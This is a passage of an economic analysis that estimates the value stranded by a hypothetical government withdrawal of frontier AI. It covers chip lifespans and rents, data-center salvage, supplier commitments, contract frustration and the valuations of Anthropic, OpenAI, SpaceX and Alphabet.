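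Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, thinks five or six years is too long a lifespan to assume for an AI chip. Nvidia argues that a chip no longer good enough for training can move on to running finished models, and later to general scientific computing. Kshirsagar replies in CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that the market for used chips is too thin for that. Nvidia's data-center sales had passed $115 billion a year, and demand for older chips had not grown to match. Buyers also need a data center to put the chips in, and the companies that have data centers are largely the ones trying to sell. A better generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, and where electricity is limited, an old chip takes up power that a new one could use to earn several times as much.

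Kshirsagar also cites the fall in the rent for an H100, from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, which he considers little more than the cost of running it. That seems inconsistent with the power figures. Ten gigawatts spread over 15 million H100-equivalents is about 0.7 kilowatts each, which costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that to allow for cooling and the rest of the server still leaves most of the $2.10 to pay for staff, the building and the chip.

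The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed contracts lasting until 2028. Demand from AI agents and image and video generators had grown faster than supply, while rising memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. SemiAnalysis concludes that chips' economic lives have lengthened, because chips earn money for longer when rents are high. The firm is not neutral, since it helps arrange chip rentals and sells price data, but its index draws on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

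By late November 2026, rental prices for AI chips were falling again. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. In an index of actual rental deals, the B300 was down 24% since mid-October and the H200 was down 16% from its recent peak. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". But Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents were still higher than at the start of the year, even as the prices AI companies charge customers fell.

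A chip's useful life therefore depends on how scarce computing is. While demand exceeds supply, even a four-year-old chip has customers, and the six years in company accounts look reasonable. If a withdrawal order removed half the customers, the shortage would end that day and owners would face Kshirsagar's thin market. An estimate that assumes six-year lives if AI continues, but very low prices after the order, gives a larger stranded value than one that applies the same view of the market to both halves of the formula.

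### Which rent to use

Expected income gives a second estimate of what the assets are worth if AI continues. Huang said in Berlin that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure brings in about $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors found that this matches what CoreWeave gets on contracts of three to six months. Customers who commit for longer pay far less. Recent three-year contracts at the data-center company IREN pay over $20 billion per gigawatt a year, and five-year contracts at several companies pay $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion.

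The valuation can vary fourfold depending on the rent assumed. At the short-term price, five years of income at $40 billion a year is worth $152 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, or three times what the gigawatt cost to build. At the five-year contract rates, the income is worth $37 billion to $71 billion, before electricity and staff. That range includes the $50 billion construction cost, so book value reasonably approximates the value of what the assets would earn under long contracts. An owner seeking compensation would have an incentive to quote the short-term price. A government could answer that this price exists only because computing is scarce, and that few customers would pay it for five years.

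### Models lose value much faster than chips

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly AI models lose value, and an analyst could easily misapply their result to chips. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies and can easily switch between them. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 AI developers between February 2024 and October 2026. For each version, they calculated revenue by multiplying the amount of text processed by the list price, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions. They tracked this share as the version aged, starting in its fourth week so that the launch period would not distort the result.

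The median frontier model lost half its share in the next twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of how customers choose between versions to work out where each version's lost share went. About four-fifths went to newer models from rival companies, and between a tenth and a third went to the developer's own newer models. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it. Developers stopped serving a version after a median of 16 months, long after most of its value had gone.

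A model can lose market share without losing revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of the year was earning only 8% less in dollars. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as that of the largest AI companies, the drop would have been 67% to 78%. Large businesses with negotiated contracts don't buy through OpenRouter and probably switch models more slowly. Some of what a developer spends on one model carries over into the next, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that this part loses 39% to 50% of its value a year.

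None of these rates applies to hardware, because the owner of a chip can load a new model the same day the old one becomes obsolete. Zhang and colleagues treat chips and models as separate assets, and convert a six-year server life into a loss of about 24% of the server's remaining value each year. A server therefore loses more dollars when it is new. Using this rate instead of equal yearly write-offs lowers the value of the five companies' AI equipment from $538 billion to $499 billion, a much smaller change than the 96% rate would produce.

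### What the chips would fetch after an order

Today's prices for used and rented chips come from a market in which few owners are selling. A small example from November 2026 suggests that these prices are sensitive to extra supply. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX, their owner, offered them to new tenants at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. An H200 does about as much 8-bit computing as an H100, so these chips were roughly 0.1% of the world's working stock. An order under scenario A, which stops frontier AI but leaves the chips in use, would put about 400 times as many on the market. Other things were also pushing rents down at the time, including the large number of new chips due in 2027 and new American rules that stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, so the discount is only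 weak evidence of how much extra supply lowers prices.

How far rents would fall depends on how much more computing the remaining customers would use if it were cheaper. Frontier AI companies use about half the total, so the others would have to double their use to keep every chip busy. If each 1% cut in rent leads them to use 1% more, rents have to halve. If they use only 0.5% more, rents have to fall by three-quarters, and if they use 2% more, by 29%. Recent experience with AI models suggests that demand does not respond strongly to price. Phillips reports that businesses used much more AI as its price fell in 2026, but that growth in their spending slowed sharply. The comparison is loose because those businesses were buying access to models rather than renting chips.

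Several things could push prices lower than this. Chip designers would also be trying to sell new chips whose buyers had canceled. Chinese AI companies, which a US order would not bind, would probably pay the most, but American rules would keep them from buying. A government that withdrew frontier AI because it was dangerous might also ban bulk sales of idle chips, since a buyer with enough of them could train a frontier model. Under scenario B, which retires the whole fleet, the chips are worth only their parts and materials.

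Low running costs would preserve some of the chips' value in scenario A. If electricity for an H100 costs 15 cents an hour or less, an owner with an empty data center would gain by renting the chip out even at about 59 cents an hour, a quarter of the March 2026 price. Owners would therefore find some work for most idle chips, though the chips' value would fall by a slightly larger percentage than their rent because running costs would not fall. It seems reasonable to assume that chips would keep between a quarter and half of their value in scenario A and none in scenario B.

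### Buildings, power connections and clean-up

An empty data center is hard to use for anything else. Even before the AI boom, abandoned ones often stood vacant for long periods with a skeleton crew, according to Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*. The newest ones are larger and more specialized, and can cover millions of square feet, with cooling and wiring that a warehouse or office tenant would not pay for. In scenario A, their most likely tenants are other data-center users, who could move in instead of building their own, but in scenario B many of those users would have lost their chips too.

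A data center's power connection may be worth more than its building. Columbia Law School notes that solar farms, wind farms and batteries now use the grid connections of former American coal plants, and suggests that data centers' new power lines could be reused in the same way. A state could also take over an abandoned center and run it as a public computing service, if the order allowed the chips to operate. But a connection is valuable only if someone nearby wants to use or supply that much electricity, and a withdrawal would free many gigawatts of capacity at once, much of it in the same few regions.

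Owners would still owe electricity companies money. Since June 2025, Ohio has required new data centers of 25 megawatts or more to pay for most of the power capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for at least eight years after an initial build-up period. Those that leave early must pay an exit fee. Such fees shift the loss from the utility's other customers to the data center's owner without changing the total. Without such a rule, households and other businesses could pay for power lines that nobody uses.

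Clean-up costs reduce salvage value further. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires owners to decommission a data center within twelve months of the end of its useful life and to post a bond to pay for the work, which includes removing cabling, electrical components and hazardous materials. Most places have no such rule, so a bankrupt owner could leave the job to the local government. Scenario B would also create a large amount of electronic waste. JPMorgan's estimates, which Parekh quotes, imply that companies will have shipped 26 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026. No good figure exists for the cost of dismantling a large AI data center, but each 1% of the original construction cost spent on this work would add about $4.6 billion to the cost of scenario B.

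Because there is so little evidence on resale, the table below uses a wide range, assuming that buildings, power and cooling equipment keep between a quarter and three-quarters of their value. The low estimates combine three-year equipment lives with the higher salvage values, and the high estimates combine six-year lives with the lower ones. Scenario A counts half of the $1.02 trillion to $1.16 trillion of AI assets outside China, in line with frontier AI's share of computing, and scenario B counts all of them.

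| Stranded value ($bn) | Chips and other equipment | Buildings, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A, low | 290 − 145 = 145 | 220 − 165 = 55 | 200 |
| Scenario A, high | 360 − 90 = 270 | 220 − 55 = 165 | 435 |
| Scenario B, low | 580 − 0 = 580 | 440 − 330 = 110 | 690 |
| Scenario B, high | 720 − 0 = 720 | 440 − 110 = 330 | 1,050 |

Salvage values account for most of the range in scenario A. With a six-year equipment life, the loss is $235 billion at the higher salvage values and $435 billion at the lower ones. Changing only the equipment life, at the higher salvage values, raises the loss from $200 billion to $235 billion. A government could narrow the estimate more by asking potential buyers what they would pay for idle chips and buildings than by settling the argument over depreciation.

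## Valuing unsold chips, supplier orders and long-term contracts

Besides the chips and buildings already in use, a withdrawal would strand suppliers' unsold chips and unfilled orders, and AI companies' commitments to rent computing power as far ahead as 2045. The best-known published totals for these additional items add up to about $4.5 trillion, more than four times the highest estimate for scenario B. But the totals include goods that don't yet exist, and several of them count the same contracts.

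### What the published totals measure

The owner of goods in stock has already paid to make them. A purchase commitment, by contrast, is a contract to buy goods or services that the seller has not yet delivered. Goods on order may be half made or not started. Computing services promised for later years cannot exist yet, because nobody can store an hour of computing, and the data center that will supply them may not have been built.

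Nvidia's inventory was worth $31.6 billion in late July 2026, according to the balance sheet reproduced by OpenCapital. By late October it had grown to $39.7 billion as the company built up supplies for its new Rubin chips, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026). Over the same three months, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion, the figure in GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, to $390 billion, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory. A year earlier they were only $50.3 billion, according to the company commentary quoted by Boardroom Alpha. Revenue doubled in that year while the commitments grew almost eightfold, so Nvidia must be ordering much further ahead than before.

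Nvidia's own forecasts help explain its $390 billion of inventory and supplier orders. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter and growth of 75% in the year to January 2028, which implies sales of roughly $740 billion that year. In August, Nvidia forecast production costs of 27% to 28% of revenue. At that rate, those sales would cost about $205 billion to produce, so the inventory and orders would last about two years. This is consistent with NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in which Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that the largest parts of the commitments fall in the first three years.

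A guarantee is a promise to pay if another company does not. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-center campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI and the campus's developer meet their obligations, the guarantee costs Nvidia nothing. Journalists and investors often add guarantees to different things. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* applies the word to a sum that is largely orders for parts. The investor Tunguz reached a total of $581 billion by including Nvidia's $101 billion of shares in its customers, although those shares are an asset.

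Alphabet has larger commitments than Nvidia. At the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun, according to company remarks quoted by Fitzgerald. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

Anthropic's reported computing commitments have grown with each version of its prospectus, partly because the totals include different things. In September the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In October, Kahn reported at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The total was $895.4 billion in the filing of November 2 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*,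 2026) and $900.9 billion in an amendment eight days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Published total | Amount ($bn) | What it measures | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's inventory | 40 | Goods in stock, at cost | Nobody |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | 390 | Goods on order and factory capacity | Memory makers, TSMC and other suppliers |
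| Nvidia's Ohio guarantee | up to 105 | Payment if another company defaults | The campus's developer and its lenders |
| Alphabet's purchase commitments | 924 | Goods on order, capacity and energy | Chip, equipment and power suppliers |
| Alphabet's future leases and other obligations | 152 | Mostly use of buildings and equipment | Their owners |
| Anthropic's commitments | 901 | Computing services and leases | Cloud companies and chip owners |
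| Cloud companies' backlog | over 2,000 | Services owed to customers | Anthropic, OpenAI and other cloud customers |

The backlog figure is one that Nvidia gave investors in August for the whole cloud industry.

### Why a commitment is worth less than its face value

Much of the money is due far in the future. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. If the payments are spread evenly within each period, the total is worth about $520 billion today at a discount rate of 10%.

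Some of the total may never fall due. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or getting regulatory approval, or comes with a right to terminate. Leaving that out lowers the present value to roughly $400 billion. But the total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

The face value of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is about ten times what Anthropic has firmly promised to pay. At $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, the thirty payments from December 2026 onward come to $37.5 billion. But according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment is only about $3.75 billion, or three months of payments.

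*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that even under a firm commitment, the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver capacity. A supplier that never receives $10 billion of rent also never has to buy the chips, build the data halls or pay for the electricity. Its loss is the rent minus those costs, plus anything it has already spent and can't recover.

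### One canceled order

In this example, a cloud company orders $100 million of AI chips from a designer, which would spend $25 million making them. The proportions match the 74.8% gross margin that Nvidia reported for the October quarter. When the withdrawal order arrives, the designer has spent $15 million and can avoid spending the other $10 million by stopping work. It sells some unused memory for $5 million and scraps the rest.

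loss = price − avoidable cost − resale value = 100 − 10 − 5 = $85 million

Adding up the lost margin and the wasted work gives the same answer, 75 + 15 − 5 = $85 million. A server assembler has a much thinner margin, so it loses far less on a canceled order of the same size. The assembler's figures below are also invented.

| $ million | Chip designer | Server assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 |
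| Cost already incurred | 15 | 20 |
| Avoidable cost | 10 | 75 |
| Resale value | 5 | 12 |
| Loss | 85 | 13 |

Avoidable cost is the easiest input to get wrong. The designer may have promised its remaining $10 million to a memory maker. If the memory maker insists on payment, the designer's loss rises by $10 million to $95 million, but the memory maker receives that $10 million, so the two companies' combined loss stays the same.

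### What Nvidia's stock and orders would add

Nvidia records its inventory at cost. At the company's usual margins, the $39.7 billion of inventory would sell for about $150 billion. The estimate for scenario A assumed that installed chips would keep a quarter to half of their value. New chips would have to compete with them, so at the same discount the inventory would sell for $38 billion to $75 billion. Nvidia would lose $75 billion to $112 billion in expected income, but even the lower price would nearly cover what it had spent. In scenario B, the inventory would be close to worthless if the government also blocked exports, and Nvidia would lose the full $150 billion. The amount of compensation would depend on whether the government chose to cover cost or selling price.

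Write-downs on this scale would be new to Nvidia. In the nine months to October 2025, it set aside $3.6 billion for inventory it might not sell, up from $876 million a year earlier, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

Suppliers' unfinished goods are harder to value because Nvidia's totals don't show how far along the work is. If the $390 billion is spread evenly over three years and the goods take six months to make, $65 billion of them are in production at any time. On average they are half finished, so about $32 billion of work is at risk. Memory accounts for much of it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* appeared when Nvidia's supply commitments totaled $279 billion, so the $160 billion for memory would be more than half of the total.

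Phones and laptops also need memory, but memory already stacked to fit beside an AI processor has few other buyers. Prices would fall too, since Nvidia attributes much of the current shortage to AI. Lower prices, like lower chip rents, would only move money from sellers to buyers, so they don't belong in the total. If suppliers could recover between a quarter and three-quarters of the value of their work, they would lose $8 billion to $24 billion.

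Stock and unfinished goods together add about $85 billion to $135 billion to scenario A, and $160 billion to $175 billion to scenario B. These figures leave out the stock of AMD, Broadcom and Google. They also leave out the profit on chips that nobody has started to make, which scenario C covers.

### Who pays when a ban breaks a contract

A company that has promised to pay must normally do so even if the deal turns out badly. A government ban can release it in several ways. Under the doctrine of illegality, a court will not enforce a duty to do something the law now forbids. Frustration releases both sides when an event that neither caused destroys the purpose of the contract. Companies can also write a force majeure clause into the contract, listing events such as wars or government orders that suspend or end their duties. Many of these clauses do not excuse non-payment.

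Scenario B is simpler. The order would forbid data-center owners to run the chips, so their customers would generally owe nothing for the computing they didn't receive. In scenario A, the owner could still lawfully supply the chips and the AI company could still lawfully pay for them, so to avoid paying, the AI company would have to argue that the ban had frustrated the contract.

Two California decisions from 1944 show how uncertain that argument would be. In *20th Century Lites v. Goodman*, the court released a business from its contract to rent a neon sign after a wartime order banned lighting such signs at night. In *Lloyd v. Murphy*, the government had restricted sales of new cars, but the court held a car dealer to its showroom lease because the dealer could have foreseen the restriction and the building still had other uses. AI chips also have other uses, and an AI company that had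 warned investors about the dangers of its product would struggle to argue that a ban was unforeseeable.

Under its largest contracts, Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, subject to some exceptions. If a government ban is one of those exceptions, the cloud companies bear the loss. If it isn't, they would still bear most of it, because Anthropic would have no sales and could pay only a fraction of what it owes.

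A US government order would not stop a South Korean memory maker from delivering, so Nvidia might have to pay for memory it could no longer use. That would depend largely on which country's law governs the contract, as would Nvidia's right to recover deposits. English law generally lets a buyer recover advance payments if the contract is frustrated, less an allowance for what the seller has spent.

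In the example of the canceled order, a court could refuse to excuse the cloud company and award the designer its lost profit and wasted costs, minus the resale proceeds. The cloud company would then pay the same $85 million. If the court excused the cloud company, the designer would bear that loss. A government could avoid years of such lawsuits by stating in the withdrawal order which contracts it ended and who could claim.

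### Netting commitments between companies

The earlier example of the lab and landlord shows how to remove the duplicates. Customers will pay the lab $200. The lab has promised the landlord $130 in rent, the landlord has ordered $100 of chips, and the designer has ordered $20 of parts. These three commitments total $250. The suppliers' backlogs contain the same three contracts, so adding them counts each contract twice and brings the total to $500.

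To net the commitments, an analyst lists each contract once, with the company that pays and the company that receives. Each company's net position is what it expects to receive minus what it owes to others in the chain.

| Company | Expects to receive ($) | Owes to others in the chain ($) | Net ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Landlord | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Designer | 100 | 20 | 80 |
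| Parts maker | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 450 | 250 | 200 |

The payments between companies cancel out, so the net total equals what customers will pay. Subtracting the lab's $20 of other costs and the $20 the parts maker can avoid spending leaves $160, the loss already calculated for this chain.

A total larger than all expected customer spending is therefore a sign that someone has skipped this step. The $500 total is larger than that spending, and the $4.5 trillion total very probably is too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, so the published totals equal 38 years of their combined sales at that rate. The comparison is rough, because those sales are growing fast and cloud companies have many other customers, but the duplicates are easy to find. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are equivalent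 to about 14% of the cloud industry's backlog. Amazon is adding 2 million Nvidia processors by mid-2028, and Nvidia's supply commitments presumably include some of the parts for them.

Matching the two sides of every contract is laborious. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found a $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's regulatory filings. Another arrangement is spread across the filings of four companies. A separate legal entity borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for $9 billion, the shortfall would be $26 billion. Depending on the terms, Broadcom might bear all of it and the lenders none. Adding together the chips' lost value, the lenders' unpaid debt and Broadcom's payment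 would count the same $26 billion three times. Unpaid invoices could also be counted twice. Customers owe Nvidia $81 billion, largely for chips they already have, which the estimate for installed chips already covers.

Whether a company survives can still depend on guarantees. Nvidia told investors in August that its risk was limited because it could redeploy chips to other customers. That is reasonable if one AI company fails, but a withdrawal would close all the frontier companies on the same day. Nvidia expected the AI companies it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business in the following year, so it would lose those orders just as it had to pay on its guarantees.

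Commitments can also exceed customer spending even with every duplicate removed. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Kahn reports that in June its customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic can meet its commitments if sales keep growing or investors keep lending. If neither happened, its suppliers would not collect the full amount even without a withdrawal, so the government would not have caused that shortfall.

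## Valuing the AI companies

Installed equipment, unsold chips and unfinished orders account for at most about $1.2 trillion of stranded value, the high estimate for scenario B. Anthropic alone, which rents its computing, had a market value of about $2.2 trillion on December 4, 2026. Its shareholders were paying for profits the company has yet to earn, and a withdrawal would prevent it from earning them. Share prices give an estimate of that loss, but a much less reliable one than construction costs give for a data center.

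### What a share price contains

A share price reflects three things: the profits investors expect from current products, how fast they expect those profits to grow, and the chance of very large gains. Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion a year and investors discount future profits at 10% a year. If its profits stayed level forever, the company would be worth $10 billion. If they doubled three times in three years and then leveled off at $8 billion, it would be worth $66 billion. Now suppose investors also see a 5% chance that the company will dominate its industry and be worth $1 trillion in today's money. Its value becomes 0.95 × 66 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about $112 billion. Raising that chance from 5% to 6% would add $9 billion, almost as much as the $10 billion the company would be worth if its profits never grew.

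Current profits justify very little of Anthropic's price. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Growth explains more of the price, as Anthropic reports that third-quarter revenue was over twelve times that of a year earlier.

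Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a May 2026 funding round. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculates that to be worth that much, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its third-quarter rate. It would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook puts the second-quarter margin at about 44%, but says a margin below 35% would cut the company's value by 70% to 81%. By early December, investors were paying more than twice the May valuation. If value rises in proportion to revenue, that price requires about $780 billion to $1 trillion of revenue in 2030.

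In a withdrawal specifically, the chance of very large gains can make the share price overstate what shareholders lose. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up the development of its own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A government might order a withdrawal to prevent this speed-up. If it would never have allowed the plan to succeed, shareholders could not have received the resulting gains, even though the share price includes the chance of them.

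### Anthropic, share by share

Anthropic is the first listed company that does little besides make frontier models (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so its price needs no adjustment for other businesses. It sold shares at $83 on November 18, and they closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, at about $97. News reports valued the company at about $1.75 trillion that day, which implies 18 billion shares. On December 4 the price was 45% above the offer, or about $120, which makes those shares worth about $2.2 trillion.

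Not every valuation of Anthropic assumes 18 billion shares. On December 3, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave the company's value as $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave nearly $2.2 trillion at $122.14, a valuation about 40% higher at a share price only 3% higher.

The lower valuation covers only the roughly 13 billion shares that already exist. The higher, "fully diluted" valuation also includes shares the company may have to issue later. The amended prospectus of November 10 listed 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the planned sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). It also listed 1.77 billion options, which let employees and others buy shares at a fixed price, and 1.07 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares if employees meet conditions such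 as staying long enough. Anthropic then sold 302 million more shares than planned, and another 313 million privately to seven business partners, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed.

These add up to 16.5 billion shares. Amazon's convertible notes probably account for the remaining 1.5 billion, since $128 billion at $83 a share is 1.54 billion shares.

| | Shares (billion) | Value at $120.35 ($bn) |
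|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the sale planned on November 10 | 13.09 | 1,575 |
| Extra shares sold to the public | 0.30 | 36 |
| Private sale to partners | 0.31 | 38 |
| Options | 1.77 | 214 |
| Restricted stock units | 1.07 | 129 |
| Amazon's notes, if converted | 1.54 | 186 |
| Total | 18.09 | 2,177 |

The first row may already include the private sale, in which case the total is $38 billion too high. The total also counts options at the full share price, although their holders must pay to exercise them. Subtracting those payments would lower the total by $18 billion for every $10 of average exercise price.

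Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of share, but only Class A and Class N have economic rights. Those rights are identical, so an analyst can use one price for both and should leave out the other classes. The founders' single Class F share, for example, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to any profits.

### Adding debt and subtracting cash

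A share price covers only what shareholders could lose. Enterprise value adds debt to include what lenders, like the bank in the server example, could also lose. It subtracts the company's cash because a withdrawal wouldn't destroy that money.

Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before the listing, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. It then raised $91.6 billion from the public and $26.0 billion from its partners, bringing its cash to about $249 billion before fees. The table already counts Amazon's notes as shares, so they shouldn't be counted again as debt. Anthropic's enterprise value is therefore about $1.93 trillion at the December 4 price ($2,177 billion − $249 billion), and $1.25 trillion at the offer price.

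According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the debt that financed the Google chips Anthropic leases is meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. An analyst could add that debt to Anthropic's enterprise value, but would then have to remove those chips from the data-center estimate to avoid counting them twice.

Debt will probably matter more in later estimates. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more cash than its business brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest data-center owners to keep running such deficits through 2027, which they can cover by using up savings, selling shares or borrowing. The more they borrow, the more of the loss from a withdrawal would fall on lenders, and an estimate based on share prices alone would miss that part.

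### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has no public share price, so its valuation comes from its latest funding round. It raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). In February, OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion, or $840 billion including the new money (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*). From that $840 billion, the valuation rose by about half in less than nine months.

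The November investors bought less than 1% of the company. Investors in private companies often negotiate rights that older shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company fails. When they do, valuing every share at the price they paid overstates the company's value. The $1.25 trillion also includes OpenAI's cash, so its enterprise value is lower unless its debts are at least as large as its cash.

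SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion at its June 2026 listing price (Betz and Revell, 2026, *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire*). Its shares closed at about $161 on the first day, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut*). That value also includes its rocket and satellite internet businesses, which a withdrawal would not affect.

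Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay SpaceX a combined total of about $26 billion a year to rent chips, which gives some idea of what its AI business is worth. But nobody outside the company can say with much confidence how much investors value xAI's own models. If we assume that AI accounts for between a tenth and a half of SpaceX's $2.1 trillion value, it is worth $210 billion to $1.05 trillion. An analyst with SpaceX's accounts for each division could narrow this range.

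### Separating AI from the rest of a large company

The same difficulty arises with Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Alphabet is a good test because it sells cloud computing, makes frontier models and earns most of its money from advertising. It was worth about $3.5 trillion at the end of October 2026.

An analyst can value each business as if it were a separate company. Google's cloud division made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter, by 王's account, which is $44 billion a year, or about $36 billion after tax at 20%. A standard formula turns a year's profit into a value:

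value = yearly profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

At a discount rate of 10%, a business whose profits grow 6% a year forever is worth 25 times its yearly profit. At 3.3% growth, it is worth 15 times. At those multiples, Google's cloud division would be worth between $530 billion and $890 billion. But that range includes the email storage and ordinary databases that the division also sells, and leaves out the AI that Alphabet uses in search and advertising. It also doesn't subtract the part of the profit that Alphabet has to spend on new data centers.

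Comparing Alphabet's value today with its value before the AI boom gives an estimate of what its AI is worth without dividing up the company. Alphabet was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If it had grown 10% a year since then, it would have been worth $1.9 trillion in October 2026, so AI would account for the remaining $1.6 trillion of its roughly $3.5 trillion value. However, this estimate depends mostly on the starting date. Technology shares were unusually cheap in late 2022, and starting from Alphabet's peak of about $2 trillion in November 2021 gives $3.2 trillion without AI, which leaves only $0.3 trillion for AI.

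Price moves on AI news offer another approach. If investors learn that AI revenue will be lower than they thought, a company that depends heavily on AI should fall further than one that doesn't:

AI share of value = percentage fall in share price ÷ percentage fall in expected AI revenue

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's reported annual revenue was corrected from about $70 billion to about $50 billion, a drop of 29%. If the AI part of each company's value fell by the same percentage, Oracle's 6% fall that day would mean AI made up 21% of its value, and CoreWeave's 8% fall would mean 28%. The CoreWeave result is plainly wrong, since the company does little except rent out AI computing. Investors were reconsidering only OpenAI, whose customers were spending no less than before.

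Similar news can also move companies' shares in opposite directions. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all reported fast cloud growth and enormous spending in the last week of October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, Amazon's fell about 7% in late trading and Microsoft's rose about 4%. Part of Alphabet's fall came from search revenue, which grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, amid fears that AI was drawing people away from Google's search engine. A withdrawal would remove that threat, so Alphabet's gain in search would offset some of its loss in AI.

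### A rough total for the largest companies

Valuing businesses separately is the easiest of these methods to apply to several companies at once. It also avoids counting Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic twice, because operating profit excludes gains on shareholdings.

| Business | Yearly profit after tax ($bn) | Value at 15 times profit ($bn) | Value at 25 times profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
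| Amazon's cloud division | 57 | 850 | 1,420 |
| Google's cloud division | 36 | 530 | 890 |
| Microsoft's Azure | 40 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia's data-center business | 239 | 3,590 | 5,980 |

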